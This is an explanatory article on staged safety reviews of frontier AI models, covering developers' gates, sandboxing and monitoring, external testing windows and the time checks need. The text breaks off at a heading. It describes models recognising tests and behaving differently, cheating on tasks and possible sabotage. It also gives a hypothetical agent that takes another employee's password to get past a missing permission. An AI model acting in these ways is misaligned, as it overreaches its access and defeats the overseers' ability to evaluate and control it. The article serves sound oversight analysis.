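# Staged safety review of AI models under compressed release schedules

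## What a staged safety review is and what it means for it to hold

In a staged safety review, an AI developer decides at several points between training and public release whether a new model may go on to the next step. Developers apply it to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, because nobody fully knows what such a model can do until people test it. The model might help a user build a weapon or break into a computer network, or it might act against the wishes of the people running it.

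The decision points are called stage gates. A model may pass a gate only after people have reviewed specified safety checks. A check is one piece of safety work that informs the decision at the gate, such as a test of the model's hacking skill or a red-team exercise, in which people or programs try to make the model or its safeguards fail.

Robert Cooper, a Canadian professor who studied why new industrial products succeed or fail, developed staged review in the 1980s as a way for businesses to manage product development. At each gate between stages, managers compared the results so far with criteria they had set in advance, then chose to continue, stop, pause or redo the work. Cooper's gates mostly protected the company's money, but a safety gate also has to protect people outside the company.

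### The three stages at OpenAI

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), one of the fuller published accounts of such a process, divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model advances to the next stage.

Those safeguards come in layers, with several guarding against the same harm so that one can fail without the harm occurring. OpenAI has four layers, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the post. Alignment means training the model to behave as its developers intend. Security and sandboxing limit the files, tools and networks the model can reach. Blocking safeguards check requests and actions and stop the dangerous ones. Monitoring checks for abnormal behaviour so that staff can step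 in.

During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in closed environments. It does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm, so it relies on sandboxing and monitoring. Training runs without live internet access, behind three nested barriers, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models repeatedly try to break out. 日本時事新聞 reports that a central system called Control Room cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

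Internal deployment begins when employees use the model for practical work outside the sandbox. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI regards as a major change in risk. Before this step, staff test the model's alignment and its monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. Some tests target a known failure, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay records of real work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to see how the new model tends to behave.

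External deployment opens the model to the public, including people who want to misuse it. OpenAI runs a broader set of evaluations beforehand, attacks the model with an automated system, and publishes the results in a document called a system card. Outside organisations also test the most capable models, and staff review the alerts that monitoring raised during internal deployment. Shortening the internal stage therefore yields less evidence for the release gate, even if no tests are cancelled.

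### What a gate consists of

A working gate needs evidence, reviewers, a decision and the power to stop a release. OpenAI's release rules provide all four, at least on paper. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two reports that supply the evidence. The Capabilities Report covers whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, and the Safeguards Report covers how well the protections work. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews both reports, assesses the residual risk (what remains once the safeguards are in place) and makes a recommendation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can then approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. These details may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according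 to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

A companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, states the power to stop a deployment most clearly. If the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless further safeguards reduce the risk. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The company wrote the document to comply with California and EU law, and the board of its Irish subsidiary exercises oversight for EU purposes. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document in May, it said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

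Outsiders have recently gained a role too. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will get access to things like saved versions of models, source code and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The four groups will assess and report, but they have no vote on whether a model advances. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

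OpenAI's review requirements are much stricter before release than before internal use. The Frontier Governance Framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and internal ones only "in some cases". The November post requires a review before internal deployment but makes the SAG's involvement optional, saying only that the resulting determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The main exception is for the most dangerous models. Safeguards against misuse must be ready before deployment for models at the capability level OpenAI calls High, but during development for those at the level it calls Critical, whether or not the company plans a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* identifies Astra as the first model at the Critical level. In September 2026, OpenAI judged it able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The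 company has since argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, for requiring written safety arguments during training, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

### Where other developers put their gates

OpenAI's rules are an example of a frontier safety policy, a developer's published set of rules linking a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it requires. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023. That same year, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended the basic steps: setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific safeguards at each one, and being prepared to pause if the safeguards are missing.

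Twelve companies had published such policies by the end of 2025. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), all twelve provide for accountability in some form, and nine specify when or how often to run evaluations. Eight state conditions for halting development, and nine state conditions for halting deployment. In the other three policies, METR found checks and overseers but no stated condition under which a bad result stops a launch.

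Google DeepMind ties its gates to a model's capabilities. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the version METR examined, defines "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. The levels cover misuse, misalignment and the automation of AI research. METR counts the company among those with conditions for halting both development and deployment.

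Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also has a review process before internal deployment. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes this process and treats harm from internal use separately from harm by outside customers. How far the process binds the company is in dispute. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi reproduces complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin objects that the compliance framework Anthropic publishes beside its main policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment, and that the main policy no longer commits the company to stop on its own.

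Vague wording is common across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as a pause, and the researchers often could not tell who held the final decision or a veto. They scored only the written policies, and a company may well behave better or worse than its policy. Several of the policies have since changed. Still, unclear veto power is a serious problem for a review under time pressure, because it is hard to rely on a stop that no specific person has the authority to order.

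### Three ways for a review to fail

A review holds only if staff carry out the checks, the checks would reveal a serious flaw, and a bad finding stops the next step. A shorter schedule can undermine any one of these.

Skipped checks are the easiest to notice. Someone cancels an exercise, or runs it after the decision, and the records have a gap.

Weak checks are harder to see, because a test that misses a flaw produces the same clean report as a test of a sound model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concedes that nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet, so all of the company's tests are proxies. Models may also recognise a test and change their behaviour, not always for the better. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the evaluation itself respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave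 better in production, so the tests kept some value for comparing models. But a test environment that looks real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, which makes rerunning last year's tests a risky shortcut.

Anthropic has made a similar point about its own field, writing that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it," as quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. One of its examples is a model that handles a harmful first message well but gives in by the fifth, which a tester who sends only single messages will never see.

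Whether a staged review can stop a release depends more on people than on tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He runs Anthropic, so he faces this choice himself. OpenAI says it held back a model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

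The three conditions form a chain, which a little arithmetic makes plain. For a dangerous flaw that is present in the model:

P(review stops it) = P(check carried out) × P(flaw found, if carried out) × P(next step stops, if found)

If each of the three factors is 0.9, the review stops the flaw about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If haste cuts the middle factor to 0.5, the figure falls to about 41%, even though staff carry out as many checks as before. These numbers are invented, but the factors multiply in the same way whatever their values. One minus the middle factor is the miss probability, the chance that a check fails to find a dangerous flaw that is present.

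In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to give its staff a new coding agent on Friday. The gate requires a capability test, a red-team exercise, a monitoring test and the review group's signature. The agent has one serious flaw. Several hours into a job, if it lacks a permission, it looks for another employee's password and uses it. The red team has two days instead of the usual ten, so it tries only 20-minute tasks and finds nothing wrong. The monitoring passes its test, which uses examples from the previous model. The review group reads the clean reports and signs.

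If the red team instead gets its full ten days, it catches the agent taking a password and writes up the finding. The group reviews the finding, schedules a fix for next month, and lets the launch go ahead. It can truthfully confirm on the form that it has reviewed all findings. The unresolved finding becomes review debt, which the developer carries into the next stage.

In both versions, every box is ticked truthfully, and the agent still reaches the staff with its flaw uncorrected. An auditor with only the checklist could not tell either case from a sound review. It would help the auditor to know how long the test tasks ran, whether the tests had ever caught a deliberately planted flaw, and what happened after the last bad result.

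### When a shorter schedule does no harm

Compression is a cut in the time between stages without a matching cut in the work the checks require. If a developer cuts the time between stages from six weeks to three, the review may still be as good as before if the work has shrunk or starts earlier.

Automation can reduce the work a review requires. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a promising case. The company wanted an internal method at least as good as its bug bounty, in which hundreds of outside participants look for ways around its safeguards. It built an automated red-teaming system, compared it with bounties on its biological weapons safeguards that ran from April 20 to September 11, 2026, and declared the goal met on October 6, almost three months early. This is Anthropic's own assessment, and it covers one kind of check. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk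 framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI's 2025 framework also combined automated tests with in-depth reviews. Such automation helps with a short schedule only if the automated check finds what the slower one would have found.

Testers can also start before training ends by using a checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through training. The developer may release a different version, so some of the early results need to be confirmed on the final one.

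Extra time improves a review only if somebody uses it for safety work. Anthropic is keeping its new models six weeks behind schedule until January 2027, or longer if its progress by then is unsatisfactory, and has moved dozens of employees to safety work, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese described a rule with no fixed date, under which researchers whose training runs fall short of the new requirements must wait "as long as it takes", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

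So the number of days allowed for review means little until it is compared with the work required. Someone judging a faster schedule should measure the time reviewers get, work out the time their checks need, and use the gap to estimate how much more likely a dangerous flaw is to get past every layer. They should then find out who can order a halt and whether that person would do so close to a launch date. Redesign should come after both steps, because more testers will not help if executives overrule them, and a stronger veto will do little if the tests find nothing.

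## How much time outside testers have been given

Most public evidence on review time concerns outside testers. Developers rarely publish how many days their own staff spent on a check, but they and the testers sometimes publish the dates of an external test. The testers include METR, Apollo Research, the biosecurity group SecureBio, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Each gets an evaluation window, the period in which it has access to a model before someone makes a decision about it.

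### How to count the days

Some people count a testing window from first access to launch, some stop when the tester delivers results, and some count only the days of active work. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and METR got access four weeks before that. METR delivered preliminary results on August 1, about three weeks after access began, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's list of published testing dates. For a stage gate, the count should end when the results are due, because later findings come too late for the decision.

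Testers cannot spend that whole period testing. They need time to connect their software to the model, and they may have to wait for the developer to answer questions. Researchers also often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its usage cap, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). If the cap halves a team's testing speed for eight days, the team loses the equivalent of four days. When the developer supplies a new checkpoint, testers may have to repeat work they did on the old one.

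The calculation is a subtraction, in which a day lost for two reasons counts once:

Usable days = working days from first access to the results deadline − days lost to set-up − days lost to usage limits − days spent on results that a new checkpoint makes obsolete

METR published dates for its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, and describes the evaluation as taking two weeks. METR received early checkpoints on November 4 and November 7, and learned on November 11 that the November 7 checkpoint was final. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14.

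METR had nine weekdays between first access and the preliminary report. Apart from results that clearly concern the early checkpoint, everything it published came from runs after the bug warning. That left three weekdays before the preliminary report, or six if METR kept testing until it published on November 19. METR therefore had roughly one week of the two-week window, at best, to collect its final data.

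The earlier days still had some value. METR used the early checkpoint to find broken tasks in its test set, and on November 10 it got OpenAI's answers to its most important questions about the model. So the subtraction is most useful for estimating how long testers had with the version that mattered, but it understates the total work they did.

### The published windows

Several rows in the table below, marked "list only", rest solely on miclchen's list and are unverified. miclchen compiled the list with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, made spot checks and corrections, and advises readers to consult the original sources. The list matches METR's dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, but it attributes to "Stein et al." a sentence that appears word for word in a footnote in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability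 Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

| Model and release date | Tester | Window | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 (history) | External groups | "A number of weeks" | miclchen, list only |
| o1-preview, September 2024 (history) | METR | 6 days | miclchen, list only |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | miclchen, list only |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint | miclchen, list only |
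| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) | miclchen, list only |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work; access began 4 weeks before release | METR for access; miclchen for the work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Under a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen, list only |
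| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | First access January 24; length not stated | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen, list only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Length not stated | METR's evaluation report |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | UK AISI | No window found | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | No window found | – |
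| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | – | No window found | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | – | No window found | – |

Ten rows give a specific length for the testing window. Only three of those windows lasted at least two weeks, and all three were for METR's tests of OpenAI models. The other seven ran from three working days to eight days.

The windows have lengthened as well as shortened over time. If the unverified rows are right, METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5 in less than a year, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR judged that model a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, which makes a shorter window easier to defend. Anthropic's record has no comparable peak. UK AISI had under a week, then eight days, then three working days with three successive Claude models, although those figures may cover tests of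 different scope.

The number of days also doesn't show how many people did the testing or what they could see. Charnock and colleagues assume constant staffing when they compare short and long windows, so more days mean more hours of expert work, but in practice staffing varies. Access varies too. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), some testers got versions of a model with fewer safeguards, and some could read the model's reasoning. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said OpenAI had given testers much more access than usual for GPT-5. She credited that access, along with better methods, for a more meaningful evaluation than METR had managed on earlier models.

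For the newest models, public figures on testing time are hard to find. METR (2026) listed the kinds of access it had to GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without safeguards and the model's raw reasoning, but gave no dates. Its main result, an estimate of the model's time horizon, was inconclusive. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. Without knowing how long METR had, outsiders cannot tell whether more time might have settled the question.

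UK AISI tested Claude Opus 5 for hacking skill and alignment, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, 2026, but none of GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Other groups may have tested those two, and the length of the testing period may have been published for any of these models. Blanks in the table are not evidence that testing was short.

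### The Financial Times report and OpenAI's reply

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a much steeper decline than the table suggests. GPT-4 had six months of testing, while people testing o3 had only days, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with competitors. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers got less than a week, and quotes one who thought the company should be getting more cautious as its models improved.

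The complaints also concerned which versions of the models were tested. Testers may fine-tune a model (train it further on specialised data) to find out how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also criticised the company for testing checkpoints that it then continued to develop.

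OpenAI replied that automated testing had made its process more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no common standard required fine-tuning tests, and said it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

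The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the decline, because it compares the length of a whole testing effort with the time that individual testers got. miclchen quotes OpenAI as saying that it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, but finds no published figure for how long any of them had access. An expert who joined late may have had only a few weeks. If METR had 15 days or more with o3, as the list indicates, the time testers had before the same launch varied a good deal.

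OpenAI's reply is also incomplete. Automation can shorten the company's own tests, but an outside group with different methods still needs time to run them. The claim about checkpoints is stronger, since a small difference between versions may not affect the result. But seven months later, during METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a checkpoint that OpenAI had declared final turned out to have a possible bug serious enough to justify running the tests again.

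### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo got an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26. Anthropic released the model on February 5, 12 days after Apollo first got access, but miclchen reports that Apollo has described its actual testing window as shorter.

In preliminary tests, Apollo saw no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being tested (known as verbalised evaluation awareness), which makes its good conduct weak evidence. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which it expected to take significant time, so it gave no formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic warn readers in their joint summary not to treat Apollo's testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

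Apollo was short of time, but the model also recognised its tests. Apollo might have reached a conclusion in the same window if the model had not recognised them, and a longer window would have helped only if Apollo could have designed tests that looked real. Apollo's decision is therefore good evidence that a short window can stop testers from adapting when their existing methods fail, but weaker evidence that the window was too short for testing in general.

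UK AISI did reach findings on the same model in three working days. It tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research if a developer used it internally, and found no sabotage in its set of tasks. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for each of two earlier models. But when UK AISI showed it pairs of conversations and asked which was a test, Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80% of the time, more often than either earlier model.

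The model was better at recognising tests and, in this set of tasks, less likely to mention that it had recognised one. UK AISI acknowledged that this complicated its results. It also tried only a limited number of scenarios and did not look at other ways the model might cause harm. A team with a prepared set of tasks can evidently make useful comparisons in a very short time. But the result supports only a narrow claim, and someone who reads "tested" in a release announcement could easily think the testing showed more than it did.

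Anthropic published both accounts, including Apollo's refusal to draw a conclusion, which is better practice than only listing the two groups as testers. But it released the model while Apollo's question was still unanswered. A review that counts completed checks should treat an inconclusive test like this as missing evidence.

### The 20-day standard

Two documents, both quoted here from miclchen, offer a benchmark for these windows. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, covers how companies that sign it should assess the most serious risks of their models. It calls at least 20 business days "appropriate" for most of those risks and most ways of testing for them. AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations, calls at least 20 business days "often necessary" when testers assess substantially new systems.

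It is not entirely clear how binding the EU figure is. Charnock and colleagues describe 20 days as appropriate for most evaluations in one passage and as something the Code requires in another. The softer wording, which miclchen quotes, leaves room for exceptions. One short test would not by itself prove that a company had broken the Code, since another tester may have had longer with the same model.

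None of the specific windows in the table clearly reaches 20 business days, or four calendar weeks. GPT-5 comes closest, with 20 weekdays between METR's first access and the day before release, but METR delivered its preliminary results on the seventeenth of those days, and it is unclear whether it kept its access until the release. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had nine weekdays from first access to preliminary report, before subtracting any time for the change of checkpoint and the bug. UK AISI had three days with Claude Opus 4.6, or 15% of the benchmark. That model came out after the Code did, and Anthropic lists the Code among the rules that its compliance framework covers.

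A 20-day window may not suit every test. Charnock and colleagues note that a longer window takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The model can also change so much during those four weeks that testers end up studying a different version from the one the public gets. They suggest that basic access might be enough for a minor update. For a major update, they argue that testers given one to three weeks often find only the obvious problems, because they cannot build new tests or repeat failed ones. If a developer offers less than 20 days, a reviewer can reasonably expect it to explain which work it has dropped or why the work takes less time.

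### Who decides what gets published

The table is probably skewed, though it is hard to know in which direction. miclchen's list includes only models with a published testing duration, and many others had outside testing without one. Companies might prefer to advertise generous windows, while testers have reason to mention a short window when it limits their conclusions.

Contracts may also prevent testers from publishing some dates. OpenAI requires outside testers to submit their work for approval before publication, to protect confidential information and check facts. The contract excerpts it has released also make the terms of the agreement confidential, which could include the length of access. METR still published detailed dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under such an arrangement. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions on that model or on GPT-5.6 Sol. But it warns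 the public not to rely on these evaluations as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information.

Testers have little bargaining power over the dates. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios did not name them or give figures for particular models, so their account doesn't supply the figures missing from the table. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said on the record that the windows are short and access is limited because companies give access voluntarily, which means testers have to "stay on their good side". A group that demands more time risks not being invited to the next test.

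OpenAI has allowed more time for at least one kind of outside work. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it asked outside experts to review its tests of how dangerous a modified version could become. The review took several weeks, and OpenAI changed its testing process in response. However, its account of external testing gives no minimum period for any kind of assessment.

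Even less information is available about how much time the developers' own staff had. Anthropic describes testing several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during training, so its internal work began before a final model existed. It also says that staff used the model to debug the evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". The company warns that, if schedules remain compressed, teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. It considered the risk small in this case, partly because its evaluations had found no sign of dangerous hidden goals. But the model had helped to repair some of the software used in those evaluations, so this reassurance depends partly on the tools in question.

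## How much time the checks need

METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a frontier model's skill at long software tasks, even though it already has the tasks and software for the test, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A full review of a dangerous capability also needs time to design tests for that danger, and time for the developer to fix the model if the tests find a problem.

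A staged safety review has six steps: design, elicitation and tooling, runs, analysis, mitigation and retest. Each step depends on the one before it, so they form the review's critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps, which sets the shortest time the review can take. Speeding up one step can save at most the time that step took.

### From design to retest

In the design step, testers decide which danger to look for, which tasks would reveal it and what result would count as a warning. For biological, chemical and hacking risks, they can choose from automated tests, red-teaming by experts, and trials that measure how much a model helps people, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). An automated test such as LAB-Bench, which has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on biology research, does not have to be redesigned for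 each model. But it is a poor imitation of real misuse, in which a person tries something, fails and asks again.

New tests take longer to prepare, and testers need them more often as models reach top scores on the old ones. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking test, using serious, unpublished software flaws. His team would have to buy details of those flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against governments. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks so it can measure how long each takes a skilled person. A task that takes someone 40 hours therefore needs at least a working week of preparation. Testers can do nearly all of this work before the model arrives. Extra compute does little to speed up test design, because the slow part is expert judgement.

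Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. METR connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its work, and tests the model on a small set of practice tasks. METR then chooses the best scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. Testers can build the tools ahead of time, but they discover a new model's quirks only once they have access to it.

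METR's early evaluations of OpenAI's models show the effect of keeping this step short. METR found that o1-preview and o1-mini did no better than the best public model it had tested, but it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". When it tested o3, seven months after o1-preview, it tried only simple scaffolds and expected that more elicitation would raise the scores, as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. Both evaluations showed the minimum the models could do, but deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release requires an estimate of the maximum.

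Developers can save testers some time by sharing more. Charnock and colleagues give the example of log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word and let testers get a reliable estimate from fewer runs. But learning to use deeper access takes time, and a team with only a few days may not have time to read the extra documents. Testers can also ask the developer whether the tests missed anything. Many of METR's checks against underestimating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on OpenAI's assurances that METR had overlooked no important tool or elicitation technique. Asking is much quicker than searching, but it leaves the outside test partly dependent on the developer's word.

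The runs are the easiest step to speed up. METR makes six attempts at each task, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory these take about a day, but METR has to restart some when the software breaks or a task needs repair. More compute allows more attempts at once, if the developer's usage caps permit it, but doesn't shorten a single long attempt. This matters for the tests in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), whose tasks would take a person days or weeks and involve many steps that depend on each other. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) points out that problems with an agent's memory, or with large groups of agents working together, are also harder to bring out in a short test.

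In the analysis step, METR looks for runs in which the model cheated or ran out of its computing allowance. AI models and keyword searches flag some of the suspicious runs, and staff find others. Several people then check them and settle the scores. Testers also have to work out what the scores mean. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative outside the settings tested. Judging whether an odd result points to a danger or a broken test still takes experienced people.

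Outside testers have to wait while the developer mitigates the problems, which may mean retraining the model, adding a filter or removing some of the model's tools. The testers then repeat the failed tests on the repaired model and check that the repair has not caused new problems. Having the test software ready speeds up the retest. But if the developer trained the model on the tasks it failed, testers need new ones, because the model may have learned to pass only those.

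### A 26-day review

Some shortcuts save little time, as this invented schedule shows. The table gives the working days each step takes with no shortcuts, with twice the compute, and with the first two steps finished before the model arrives.

| Step | No shortcuts | Twice the compute | First two steps done early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Elicitation and tooling | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Runs | 4 | 2 | 4 |
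| Analysis | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mitigation | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Retest | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **26** | **24** | **16** |

Doubling the compute saves two days, because it halves only the time spent on runs. Even if the runs took no time, the review would need 22 days. Preparing in advance saves ten days, but that estimate is optimistic because some elicitation has to wait for the model. Testers could do part of the elicitation on an earlier checkpoint.

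Suppose the developer offers an 8-day window. A team that has prepared can finish the runs and the analysis in exactly that time, which is enough if it finds nothing serious. If it finds a dangerous flaw, the developer needs five more days to repair it and the testers need another three to confirm the repair, so the window is eight days too short. Doubling the compute as well would free two days, which is not enough even for the repair.

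The first repair may also fail. If each attempt has a 50% chance of working, the developer needs two attempts on average, each followed by a retest. The 26-day review then takes 34 days on average.

Real review windows are often closer to 8 days than to 26. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days, a figure not in the previous section's table. It used five tasks, called its evaluation preliminary and assessed only the model's effect on the speed of AI research at Anthropic, not its alignment. Ten business days may be reasonable for a question that narrow, but a developer could not fairly present the result as a review of the whole model.

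### A trial that takes eight weeks

Some checks take longer than any testing window reported for a recent model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either only the internet or the internet plus the leading AI models of the time. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

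The trial ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Faster computers would not have shortened it, because one task required participants to keep human cells alive through three rounds of growth and transfer, and they had to wait for the cells to grow. Participants also needed time to make mistakes and start again, which was part of what the trial measured.

Even an eight-week trial gave a rather uncertain result. Only four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. With so few successes, the researchers found no significant difference but could not rule out that the models more than doubled a beginner's chances. A shorter trial would probably have had fewer successes still. Recruiting more people would have narrowed the uncertainty, at greater cost, but the cells would still have taken as long to grow.

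OpenAI released GPT-5 with two weeks of the trial left. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, Anthropic had also released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A developer can't wait for a trial like this on every model, so it has to combine trial results from older models with quick tests of the new one. This is reasonable if the quick tests reflect what people can do in a laboratory. But models already did very well on written biology tests, and Hong and colleagues found no comparable benefit in laboratory work. The quick tests may therefore exaggerate the danger, at least for the models of 2025. Finding out whether newer models have closed that gap would require another trial, which would also take months.

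### When new models arrive faster

In the examples so far, the reviewers are free when the model arrives. If one team reviews every model, a faster release schedule can leave the team no time to catch up after a difficult case.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough idea of the effect. Its simplest standard model, called M/M/1, assumes that a single team handles one model at a time, in order of arrival. Both the gaps between arrivals and the lengths of the reviews vary at random, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution. Over the long run, the average wait before a review begins is:

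Average wait = average review length × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

Suppose the team's reviews take 10 days on average. If a new model arrives every 15 days on average, the team is busy two-thirds of the time and models wait 20 days on average for a review to start. If one arrives every 11 days, the team is busy 91% of the time and the average wait rises to 100 days, five times as long, although models arrive only about a third more often. If models arrived every 10 days or more often, the queue would grow without limit.

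The 100 days is not a forecast, because developers plan their releases, so new models arrive more regularly than assumed here. If every review took exactly 10 days, the average waits would be half as long, and if models also arrived at fixed intervals, there would be no wait. Delays build up because review lengths and arrival times vary and the team has almost no spare time. Reviews of new models are likely to vary in length, since a single serious finding can add weeks.

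A 100-day wait would also mean about nine models in the queue on average, which no developer would accept. Developers would be more likely to shorten the reviews. In the same queueing model, cutting the average review from 10 days to just under 8 brings the wait back to about 20 days. A manager could easily make that cut by dropping retests, and it would look like a modest efficiency gain. A second team sharing the queue would cut the wait to less than three days without shortening any review, if the developer could find enough qualified people.

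METR, which does not control when models come out, says it has limited capacity and may skip some releases. By May 2026 it had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. An outside group can openly skip models when it has a backlog, but a developer's internal team can't if its rules require a review of every model.

### What automated review speeds up

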